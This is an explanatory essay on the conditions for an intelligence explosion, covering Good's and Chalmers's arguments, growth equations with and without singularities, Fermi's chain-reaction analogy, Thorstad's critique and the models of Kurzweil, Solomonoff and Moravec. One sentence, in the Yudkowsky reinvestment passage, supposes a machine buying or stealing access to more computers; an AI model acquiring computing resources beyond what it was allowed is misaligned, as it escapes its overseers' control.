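# Threshold Conditions for a Technological Singularity

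## What an intelligence explosion is and which growth curves it could follow

An intelligence explosion is a sustained acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI. The improved systems do that work better or faster, so the next improvement comes sooner. The conditions for such a loop to start are separate from the conditions for it to keep accelerating.

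The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" as soon as people had a machine good enough to design a better one. The version people still quote is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

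Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the repetition implicit, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on. Good's argument doesn't specify how large each step is or how long it takes. If the first machine gains 10 points on some scale, the second 5, the third 2.5, and the gains keep halving, every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Everything that later modellers added to Good's argument is an attempt to specify the size and duration of the steps.

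*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months or less, in contrast to the rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years. The idea is narrower than a general economic boom. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the difference with the economist Robin Hanson's model of scanned human brains running on computers. Copying such minds could make the world economy double within months, but Hanson does not model any mind smarter than the smartest person, or ask whether such a mind could invent a still smarter one.

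### What people mean by "singularity"

Popular writing often calls all of this "the singularity", a term that has caused confusion because it has several meanings. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), found nine in the literature. Some writers mean only that technology changes faster and faster. Others mean a point beyond which nobody today can forecast. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated superhuman intelligence as the essential feature and argued that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

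In the much stricter mathematical sense, a model has a singularity when some quantity in it becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg lists this meaning too, as "infinite progress", and adds that few if any people find it plausible. He complains that the shared word lets critics dismiss every version as unphysical, including those that predict superhuman machines but nothing infinite.

### The growth equation

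Many models of an intelligence explosion start from, or reduce to, one equation:

dA/dt = k·A^p

A is some measure of how good AI is, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the general pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the present level of A feeds into its own increase: if A doubles, the speed rises by about 41 per cent when p is 0.5, doubles when p is 1, and quadruples when p is 2. (Ord's letter for this exponent is r, which other papers reserve for a different quantity, the returns to research.)

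Setting k = 1 and starting from A = 1 gives the following values.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |

The curves differ in how long each doubling takes. With p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 0.83 units of time, the second 1.17 and the third 1.66, so growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units. With p = 2, the doublings take 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time.

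Any exponent p above 1 produces a singularity, not just 2. With these starting values, the singularity falls at time 1/(p − 1), so an exponent of 1.1 puts it at time 10. Early on, such a curve is hard to distinguish from a plain exponential. At time 0.9, the curve with p = 1.1 has reached 2.57 and the exponential 2.46, a gap that a modest measurement error would hide.

Exponential growth, the case p = 1, is not an explosion. The curve keeps getting steeper, but its growth rate, the percentage by which A rises in each unit of time, stays constant. In the equation the growth rate is k·A^(p−1), which falls as A rises if p is below 1 and increases if p is above 1. An AI industry that doubled its efficiency every month for ten years would transform the world, but its growth would still be exponential. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines an explosion as requiring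 AI progress to keep raising the growth rate. The paper mentions a mathematical singularity as another reasonable definition, and the two are equivalent in its model. They are not always equivalent, since Ord gives equations of other forms whose solutions grow faster than every exponential but never reach infinity.

### What A measures

Intelligence has no agreed unit, and the choice of scale changes the shape of the growth curve. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, a rating based on players' results, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may therefore be slower than exponential on another. A singularity depends less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

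Many modellers therefore let A stand for something easier to count, which introduces three terms from economics and computing. Compute is computing power, which developers use to train models, conduct experiments and run the finished models. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of AI capability or AI labour that a given amount of compute yields. A bakery becomes more efficient in the same sense when a new recipe yields twelve loaves per oven-hour instead of ten, a gain of a fifth without buying another oven.

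Elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If a bakery hires 1 per cent more bakers for the same kitchen and produces 0.4 per cent more bread, the elasticity of bread output with respect to bakers is 0.4. The growth exponent p is also an elasticity, because dA/dt rises by about p per cent when A rises by 1 per cent.

Once AI can do research as well as people can, the amount of AI research labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency, A. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers, who then look for further efficiencies. If better algorithms, data and methods make this loop accelerate while compute stays fixed, the result is a software-driven intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues focus on this kind because a developer can use improved software almost immediately, while better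 hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

Ord cautions that such a model strictly describes a "labour explosion", because more efficient AI means more workers of the same ability. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but it doesn't model Good's original scenario.

### Starting and continuing

An intelligence explosion can start only once machines are skilled enough at AI research that their work noticeably speeds up AI progress. Good gave an early statement of this starting condition when he described a machine "good enough" to design a better one. A separate growth condition requires each improvement to speed up further improvement by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research.

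A nuclear chain reaction shows how a process can meet the first and fail the second. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. Whether the reaction keeps growing depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in the next round for each neutron in this one. If it is 0.9, one stray neutron leads on average to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of 10 counting the first. The reaction has started, and it has multiplied its input tenfold. But every chain dies out, so a steady trickle of stray neutrons raises the neutron level tenfold and then no further.

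Enrico Fermi's team watched this happen in Chicago on 2 December 1942, in the experiment that produced the first artificial self-sustaining reaction. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* recounts how the team drew a neutron-absorbing control rod out of the pile in stages, and at each stage the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. they pulled the rod out another twelve inches. The factor reached 1.0006, and the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes, until Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

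For AI, the neutron count corresponds to the speed of progress rather than the level of AI. Suppose automation suddenly makes research ten times faster, so that k in the growth equation jumps from 1 to 10 while p stays at 0.5. The growth rate is then 10/√A. It starts at ten times its old value, which would look like a dramatic acceleration to anyone watching at that stage, but it is back at the old value by the time A reaches 100 and keeps falling.

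Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, draws the same distinction with a more detailed model. He defines the threshold using a reproduction number, which compares how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity with how much harder the next gain has become. When this number is above 1, small gains amplify from one development cycle to the next. In his basic model, more money, researchers or compute speed up progress without changing the number. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that the growth condition holds, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may look ordinary for a while.

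Yudkowsky describes an extreme case, an "intelligence fizzle", in which self-improvement starts but does not continue. Engineers build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. A million units of work then yield about 13.8 units of improvement, and reinvesting these adds only about 0.00001 units more. Yudkowsky does not think the world is like this. The case shows only that building human-level machines, even very good ones, does not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

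Yudkowsky concedes that the comparison with uranium has limits. A uranium pile repeats the same step, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice, so there is no reason to expect the multiplication factor for AI to stay constant. It could rise as machines take over more of the research, or fall as the easy discoveries run out.

### Why a model with a singularity is not a forecast of infinity

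Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity would become infinite. Modellers who use an equation with p above 1 typically expect it to stop matching reality before the date when it reaches infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reports that researchers who now apply the equation to AI software read it the same way. Exponential models have a similar weakness. Bacteria in a dish, for example, multiply exponentially only until they run short of room or food.

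Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted an equation of this form to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got an exponent of 2.01. The curve matched the data to within about 7 per cent and reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They set the date as Friday, 13 November. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite, but used the result to argue that its accelerating growth would lead to trouble and that people should control it.

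The curve was more accurate than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and population began to fall below it only around 1993, after about three decades of good predictions. The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and has since halved. The curve's good fit to two thousand years of data had given no sign that birth rates would fall. For 2020 the fitted formula predicted some 27 billion people, but fewer than 8 billion were alive.

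Some growth theorists reject any equation that reaches infinity in finite time, which in practice leaves them with exponential growth. Sandberg thinks this goes too far. A model of a complicated process doesn't have to hold forever, and one with a singularity may describe the present and near future accurately before it stops applying. Roodman (2026) takes a similar view of his own fit to the history of world output, which reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. He thinks the fit suggests that the world economy may be less stable than standard growth theory implies.

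How much the equation's eventual failure matters depends on how high the limit on A is. In the example with p = 2, A takes 0.9 units of time to reach 10 and only another 0.099 to reach 1,000. If some limit outside the model stopped growth there, the equation would still have correctly predicted a thousandfold increase, even though A never became infinite.

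## Whether machines must first surpass people at designing AI

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines because it would be better at design than people are. It could therefore improve on any machine people could design, including itself, since people would have designed it.

Good's reasoning establishes only one further improvement, and only if the machine is better at designing AI than whoever built it. Large teams build modern AI systems using a great deal of software, so a machine could be better than any individual designer but worse than the team that built it. Good's reasoning would not show that such a machine could improve on itself.

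### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues as follows:

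1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, again within decades.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. A worldwide ban on AI research would therefore prevent an explosion without refuting the argument. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was unwillingness, among people or machines.

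He gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because the evolution of intelligence may have been a rare stroke of luck that only the intelligent beings it produced could observe.

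The step from AI to AI+ relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence every day, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, since beyond some point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because people keep finding ways to improve programs and learning algorithms.

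In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) objects that Chalmers confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. He points out that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech without improving the learning algorithm behind them, and that people had made every advance in that algorithm through hard work. This is a good objection to the idea that any capable machine will automatically improve itself. It is weaker against Chalmers's second premise, which allows people to do the improving and needs only a modest gain. It has also lost some force since 2016, because machines are now given AI research as a task. Burtsev describes AI research agents that are beginning to do parts of the work of building future AI systems.

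For the step from AI+ to superintelligence, Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. Under this assumption, if the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creators by some amount δ (delta), it can design a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself. That successor can do the same, and enough such steps lead to superintelligence.

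Chalmers restates the argument for any single capacity, such as programming ability, so it does not need a general measure of intelligence. It requires that people can create a system with more of the capacity than they have, and that the best system a designer can create improves at least in proportion to the designer. If people can build a machine that programs 10 per cent better than they do, that machine can build one 10 per cent better again, and 49 such steps give more than a hundredfold gain. Chalmers requires the second condition to hold only over that range.

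Even if every premise is true, the premises imply only that superintelligence will arrive, not that progress will accelerate. If each generation takes equally long, gains of 10 per cent per generation produce exponential growth, which is not an explosion. To account for the speed, Chalmers separately assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

### Why better and better machines may not be enough

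Walsh's best-known objection is that gains in intelligence could keep halving, in which case their total would never pass a fixed limit. If the first gain is half the original intelligence, the system never exceeds twice that intelligence, however many times it improves. A smaller first gain lowers the limit. Chalmers himself mentions gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent as a way the proportionality thesis could fail, and that series levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

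Even if each generation in Walsh's series took half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time, together they would still only double the system's intelligence.

However, shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as they do if they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. Starting from 1, the level exceeds 2 after three generations but takes 12,366 to reach 10. A sceptic therefore has to show more than that gains shrink, because the outcome depends on how fast they shrink and how long each one takes.

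The computer scientist Drew McDermott put the same objection to Chalmers. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that his definitions already rule this case out, since each machine must improve on the last by at least δ. This keeps the argument valid but leaves open whether real machines could keep producing gains of that size. Chalmers accepted that the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

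He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is itself teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. One likely flaw is that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. Designing AI may well differ from teaching in this respect, but someone has to show that it does.

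Yudkowsky treats the question as one about investment. A machine uses its mental work to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work. In his view, an explosion requires a high enough return on this investment and a short enough wait for it, regardless of how the machine compares with human designers. If the return is only just enough to keep the process going, he expects an "intelligence combustion", in which AI takes over a growing share of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up gradually. For an explosion, the machine must be able to reinvest quickly, for example by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing access to more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

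Fermi's uranium pile shows why the wait matters. About 0.6 per cent of its neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, the multiplication factor would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the other neutrons alone had produced the pile's actual multiplication factor, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

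Yudkowsky's case for high returns draws on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in intelligence apparently did not become drastically harder to find. People have also never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger brains or faster neurons, as a machine could. He calls his summary of the evolutionary record "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection is a very different search process from research. The record is at most evidence against the most pessimistic view, that each step takes many times more effort than the last.

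### Sandberg's limiting factors

After a workshop on intelligence explosions, Sandberg asked an email discussion list what would limit the speed at which intelligence can amplify itself. He suggested economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and speed-of-light delays. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) answers these one by one. The article assumes a machine that understands its own design and can compete with the best human researchers, and it sets the threshold for an explosion at 100 to 1,000 times the human level.

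Loosemore and Goertzel expected companies and governments to invest heavily in any machine that came near this level, whatever the state of the economy. Investment in general-purpose AI was weak when they wrote, but their forecast has held up well. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba among the companies investing heavily in AI systems that refine themselves.

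Their answer about slow experiments is weaker. They argue that companies complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. Since it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached both limits at once, they conclude that experiments must still have room to speed up. But this shows only that experiments are not the main constraint with today's supply of scientists. If a project needs nine months of thought and one month of waiting for results, the waiting is not the main constraint. But if thought becomes a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over a month, so research speeds up only about tenfold.

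Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that cleverer experiments might shorten the wait, though nobody can say by how much. They concede that their larger figures assume experiments do not become a significant constraint. Most AI research experiments run on computers, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives the related condition that an explosion is possible only if research labour can substitute for compute easily enough.

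Loosemore and Goertzel reply that a machine can leave its own software alone and move to faster hardware if the software is too complicated for it to improve. Walsh's general objection to arguments from speed, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, does not apply here. The machine is assumed to be a good researcher already, and a good researcher who thinks a thousand times faster gets more done. The more serious problem is that Loosemore and Goertzel get the thousandfold speed-up by imagining a brain-like design moved from neurons, which signal about once a millisecond, to electronics. Today's AI systems already run on electronic chips, so they have had this speed-up from the beginning and cannot fall back on it when software progress stalls.

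Their replies on the speed of light and on bandwidth inside a single machine rest on the same comparison with neurons, so those replies give less reason to expect further speed gains than they did in 2011. Their reply on bandwidth between machines is better, because much research can be divided among separate copies that don't need constant contact.

They concede that a machine needing a supercomputer would start slowly, because its owners could make few copies. They expect falling hardware costs to permit more copies, which would help design better hardware. The point about copying is sound and important, since human experts take decades to train, while developers can duplicate a trained AI system as often as their chips allow. But in saying that feedback would "eventually lead to an explosion anyway", they assume that each round of improvement yields more than enough capability to produce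 the next.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth premise

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but rejects the hypothesis that their intelligence would then grow exponentially or faster until they exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He thinks such an unusual claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. He argues against it by citing bottlenecks, physical limits, the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and data in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance.

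Thorstad then examines the only evidence Chalmers offers for the proportionality thesis, a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers says that the gap in their design ability is relatively small, but that it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this example comes from one moment at the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then but deny that they will be high after many rounds of self-improvement.

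Thorstad also objects that the example switches between intelligence and skill at design. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but far less able to design intelligent systems. Restating the example purely in terms of design skill doesn't help, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between him and an average person was small. Both objections succeed and leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support.

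Thorstad's other main target is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which expresses the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If a system's optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its square, which is the case p = 2 in the growth equation, and in his example it becomes infinite after 18 months.

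To support his assumption that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom supposes that a system doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. He considers this broadly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with better software. Thorstad replies that transistor counts do not measure intelligence and that effort was far from constant, since by 2014 each doubling took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971. Those figures imply that recalcitrance rose. If it rises as any positive power of intelligence, the exponent p in Bostrom's model drops below 1 and growth is slower than exponential.

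One reply still open to a defender is that the growth need not last as long as Thorstad requires. He accepts that harder discoveries may not severely threaten progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A tenfold or hundredfold acceleration that then stalled would fall short of his mouse comparison but still transform AI research.

A better reply is that as difficulty rises, research effort can grow too. Chip makers kept Moore's law going through an eighteenfold fall in research productivity by adding researchers and money. In an intelligence explosion, better AI would itself supply the additional effort, and the outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty. Thorstad notes that his claim about declining productivity concerns the output from a fixed amount of research and does not limit how much research machines could supply, so his argument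 leaves open whether effort or difficulty would grow faster.

Weak support for a claim does not show that it is false. Thorstad thinks the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is a stronger claim than his arguments support. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers remain divided over whether such explosions are possible. Thorstad's view that proponents have to supply evidence about growth rates, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom did, is better supported.

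### A threshold of self-reference

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Factories make things simpler than themselves, whereas living organisms have descendants at least as complex. He concluded that there must be a critical level of "complication". Below it, each generation is simpler than the last, and above it, the process can become explosive. His design for a self-reproducing machine included a tape describing the whole machine. The machine followed the tape as instructions and copied it for its offspring.

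Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI, which they call introspection. A program is introspective if it can simulate its own operation, and it can improve itself if it also evaluates the result and rewrites its code accordingly. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure.

The mathematics begins with Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any procedure that turns one program into another and always finishes, the theorem guarantees that some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. If the procedure is "simulate this program for a limited number of steps, score the result and rewrite the code", some program must do this to itself.

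Zhang and colleagues then prove that such a program can reach any source code in a finite number of rewrites, including new versions of the part that does the rewriting. Conversely, they prove that if a finite program can work out and carry out any chosen edit to itself without being given its own code from outside, it must contain a description of itself and the machinery to read it. No general procedure can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement.

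The reachability result shows that the program can in principle reach any code, but it gives no reason to think that the program would find better versions of itself in any practical amount of time. In the proof, the program accepts every change and works through all possible strings in order until the desired code turns up. Zhang and colleagues state that their threshold does not guarantee gains in performance. Despite the result about undecidable improvement, a developer can still test a particular rewrite on a limited set of tasks.

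The most restrictive assumption for an intelligence explosion is that nothing outside the program supplies its code. An AI system working in a laboratory can read its predecessor's code from a disk and help train a new model. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system given its own code needs no internal self-description, but they do not count the result as autonomous. Ord counts building an entirely new AI system as recursive self-improvement. Chalmers had earlier argued that designing a superhuman system does not require complete self-knowledge, since machine learning and artificial evolution may reach intelligence by a quite different route from the designer's own.

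The theorems therefore describe sealed programs that rewrite themselves, but an explosion does not have to take that form. Zhang and colleagues also point out that current language models have only patchy knowledge of how they work, and that when a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, the improvement usually levels off after a few rounds. This is weak evidence for the threshold, because they name other causes of the levelling off, including unreliable self-evaluation and damage from training on AI-generated text.

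### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Walsh's series shows that surpassing human designers is not sufficient for an explosion. It is less clear whether it is necessary. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that there will be "just growth as usual" until a machine can do the work of a first-rate AI researcher, because the depth and speed of human thought will still limit progress. But a machine could meet their condition by only matching the best people, and it could still be copied many times and run faster than human thought.

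A machine worse than people at designing AI might be enough to start the process. Chalmers notes that the path to superintelligence could in principle begin below the human level, with any system able to design a sufficiently better one, though he finds it far from obvious that such systems exist. The machine also doesn't have to do all of a researcher's job. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and each copy of an AI system does a tenth of one researcher's work. Ten thousand copies add as much labour as 1,000 researchers, although each copy is less capable than any of the laboratory's staff. If this extra labour leads to more efficient software, the same chips can run more copies, which can then work on improving the software further.

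*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* states that some version of this loop already operates, with AI companies reporting faster internal research. Burtsev's model also does not tie the threshold to any particular level of intelligence.

The example of the 10,000 copies works only for research that can be divided into tasks the machines can do. If they can't do an essential step, people have to do it, and Loosemore and Goertzel are then right that human speed limits the whole process.

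## The growth models of Kurzweil, Solomonoff and Moravec

Good and Chalmers made their arguments in words, but several other people who expected a singularity wrote equations. These equations differ in whether they include a starting condition and a growth condition.

### A test for singularities

The growth equation dA/dt = k·A^p covers only one family of curves. Ord uses the more general form dA/dt = f(A), where f is any function that gives AI's current rate of improvement from its current level.

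To find out whether A becomes infinite, he adds up the time the climb takes. At a level where A rises at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding these times from the starting level A₀ all the way up gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A becomes infinite at a finite time t* if and only if this integral is finite. f must also stay above zero at every level of A, because A stops rising wherever f(A) is zero.

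If f = A² and improvement starts at level 1, reaching level A takes time 1 − 1/A. This never exceeds 1, so there is a singularity at time 1. If f = A, the time is log A (the natural logarithm), which grows without limit. If f = A·log A, the time grows extremely slowly, as log(log A), but still without limit, so there is no singularity even though doubling A more than doubles the speed of improvement.

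A·log A produces double-exponential growth, in which the number of zeros in A grows exponentially. Under ordinary exponential growth, A gains the same number of zeros in every unit of time. Starting from 10, double-exponential growth takes A to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 1 followed by 16 zeros, and each step takes 0.69 units of time.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, uses the variant A·(1 + log A), which behaves the same way but can start from 1. A reaches various levels at the following times.

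| Level of A | f = A | f = A·(1 + log A) | f = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.999 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 2.7 | 0.999999 |
| 1 followed by 100 zeros | 230 | 5.4 | just under 1 |
| infinity | never | never | 1 |

A model can fail the test and still describe an intelligence explosion, as A·log A does, because its growth rate, f(A)/A, keeps rising.

Small changes to the growth equation can determine whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec found that squaring the factor (1 + log A) brings the singularity back, at time 1. Multiplying instead by an even slower logarithmic factor gives triple-exponential growth and no singularity. Ord considers the zone between exponential and singular growth narrow in equations of this kind, but he can see how a real process might fall within it. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers, and each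 becomes slightly more productive as A grows, in proportion to log A, then f is A·log A.

### Kurzweil's extrapolation

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil popularized the singularity with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He derives it from a law in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. According to Sandberg's summary, the law holds that each stage of biological or technological evolution supplies the methods for the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more effective, it attracts more resources, which adds a second level of exponential growth. When one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limits, another replaces it.

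Kurzweil put the law into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the book (2005). In the simplest version, computing power is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows at a speed proportional to computing power. Doubling W therefore doubles its speed of growth, so W grows exponentially, which is the case p = 1.

Kurzweil thought the record showed faster than exponential growth. By his figures, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century and every year by 2005. To get this acceleration, he multiplied the speed by N, the resources devoted to computing, and let N grow exponentially with time, which produces double-exponential growth.

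Sandberg asks why resources (N) should depend on time rather than on knowledge (W). Kurzweil describes resources as depending on how well the technology works, but his equation makes them depend only on time, so the acceleration comes from outside the feedback loop. If resources rose by even 0.1 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in knowledge, the exponent on W would be 1.1 and the model would have a singularity.

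He also derived double-exponential growth from the equation dW/dt = W + W·log W, where the logarithm represents a network effect. Doubling a network's users doubles the number of people it serves but makes it only slightly more useful to each of them, so he took the total value of a network with n users to be proportional to n·log n. Here the growth rate does rise with W itself. But the network argument is about the internet's value to its users, and Kurzweil gives little reason to think that the speed of discovery follows the same formula.

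Kurzweil knew that stronger feedback gives a singularity, since the appendix works through dW/dt = W² and similar cases. He rejected these cases because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. In a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge, which Ord quotes, he could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

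This is a poor reason for choosing A·log A over A², because no finite world could sustain double-exponential growth either. In the table above, such growth passes 10¹⁰⁰ after 5.4 units of time.

None of Kurzweil's equations contains a starting condition. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he states that progress will keep accelerating "when the technology itself takes full control of its own progression". His equations use the same curve before and after machines take over research from humans. The only evidence for what machines would do is a trend that human engineers produced.

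The appendix extrapolated that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, which Kurzweil estimates at 10^16 calculations per second. According to the newsletter article *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's own later data show that $1,000 bought about a hundred times less computing power than this in that year.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doubling times

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, had described a feedback loop twenty years earlier. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and he attributed this to the work of the world's computer scientists. If machines with human problem-solving ability became as numerous as these scientists, the labour behind the trend would double, and the cost would halve every two years.

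Ord retells the idea in its simplest form. Suppose AI supplies all the labour needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In the terms of the growth equation, this is the case p = 2.

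The calculation tacitly assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of labour. If each doubling instead needs one and a half times as much labour as the last, the researchers still become twice as fast each time, so the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 years, and the singularity moves from year 4 to year 8. If each doubling needs twice as much labour as the last, every one takes two years and growth is only exponential. If it needs two and a half times as much, the doublings take 2, 2.5 and 3.1 years, and progress slows down. The growth condition for this model is therefore that the labour per doubling rises less than twofold each time. Chip makers have needed more and more research for each doubling.

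Solomonoff's own model is a little richer. He let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The community grows as people spend money on AI at a rate R, and the growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community:

dc/dt = R·x

d(log x)/dt = 0.1733·c

The constant 0.1733 makes x double every four years when c is 1. With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would then become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it would take 21.51 years.

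Solomonoff noted that c reaches infinity for any positive R, however small. Cutting spending to a thousandth of the original would delay the singularity only to about year 34. So little investment suffices because the model builds in the growth condition through the constant 0.1733, which means that a community of a given size produces the same percentage improvement each year, however advanced the computers already are. If the labour per doubling is allowed to rise, the limit is the same as in Ord's simple version, and a twofold rise with each doubling removes the singularity.

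Solomonoff identified the continued exponential fall in computing costs as the critical part of his equations. Past falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only faith, based on past performance, in those not yet discovered. He worried that the new technologies might not come, but did not consider that they might come only with steadily increasing amounts of research.

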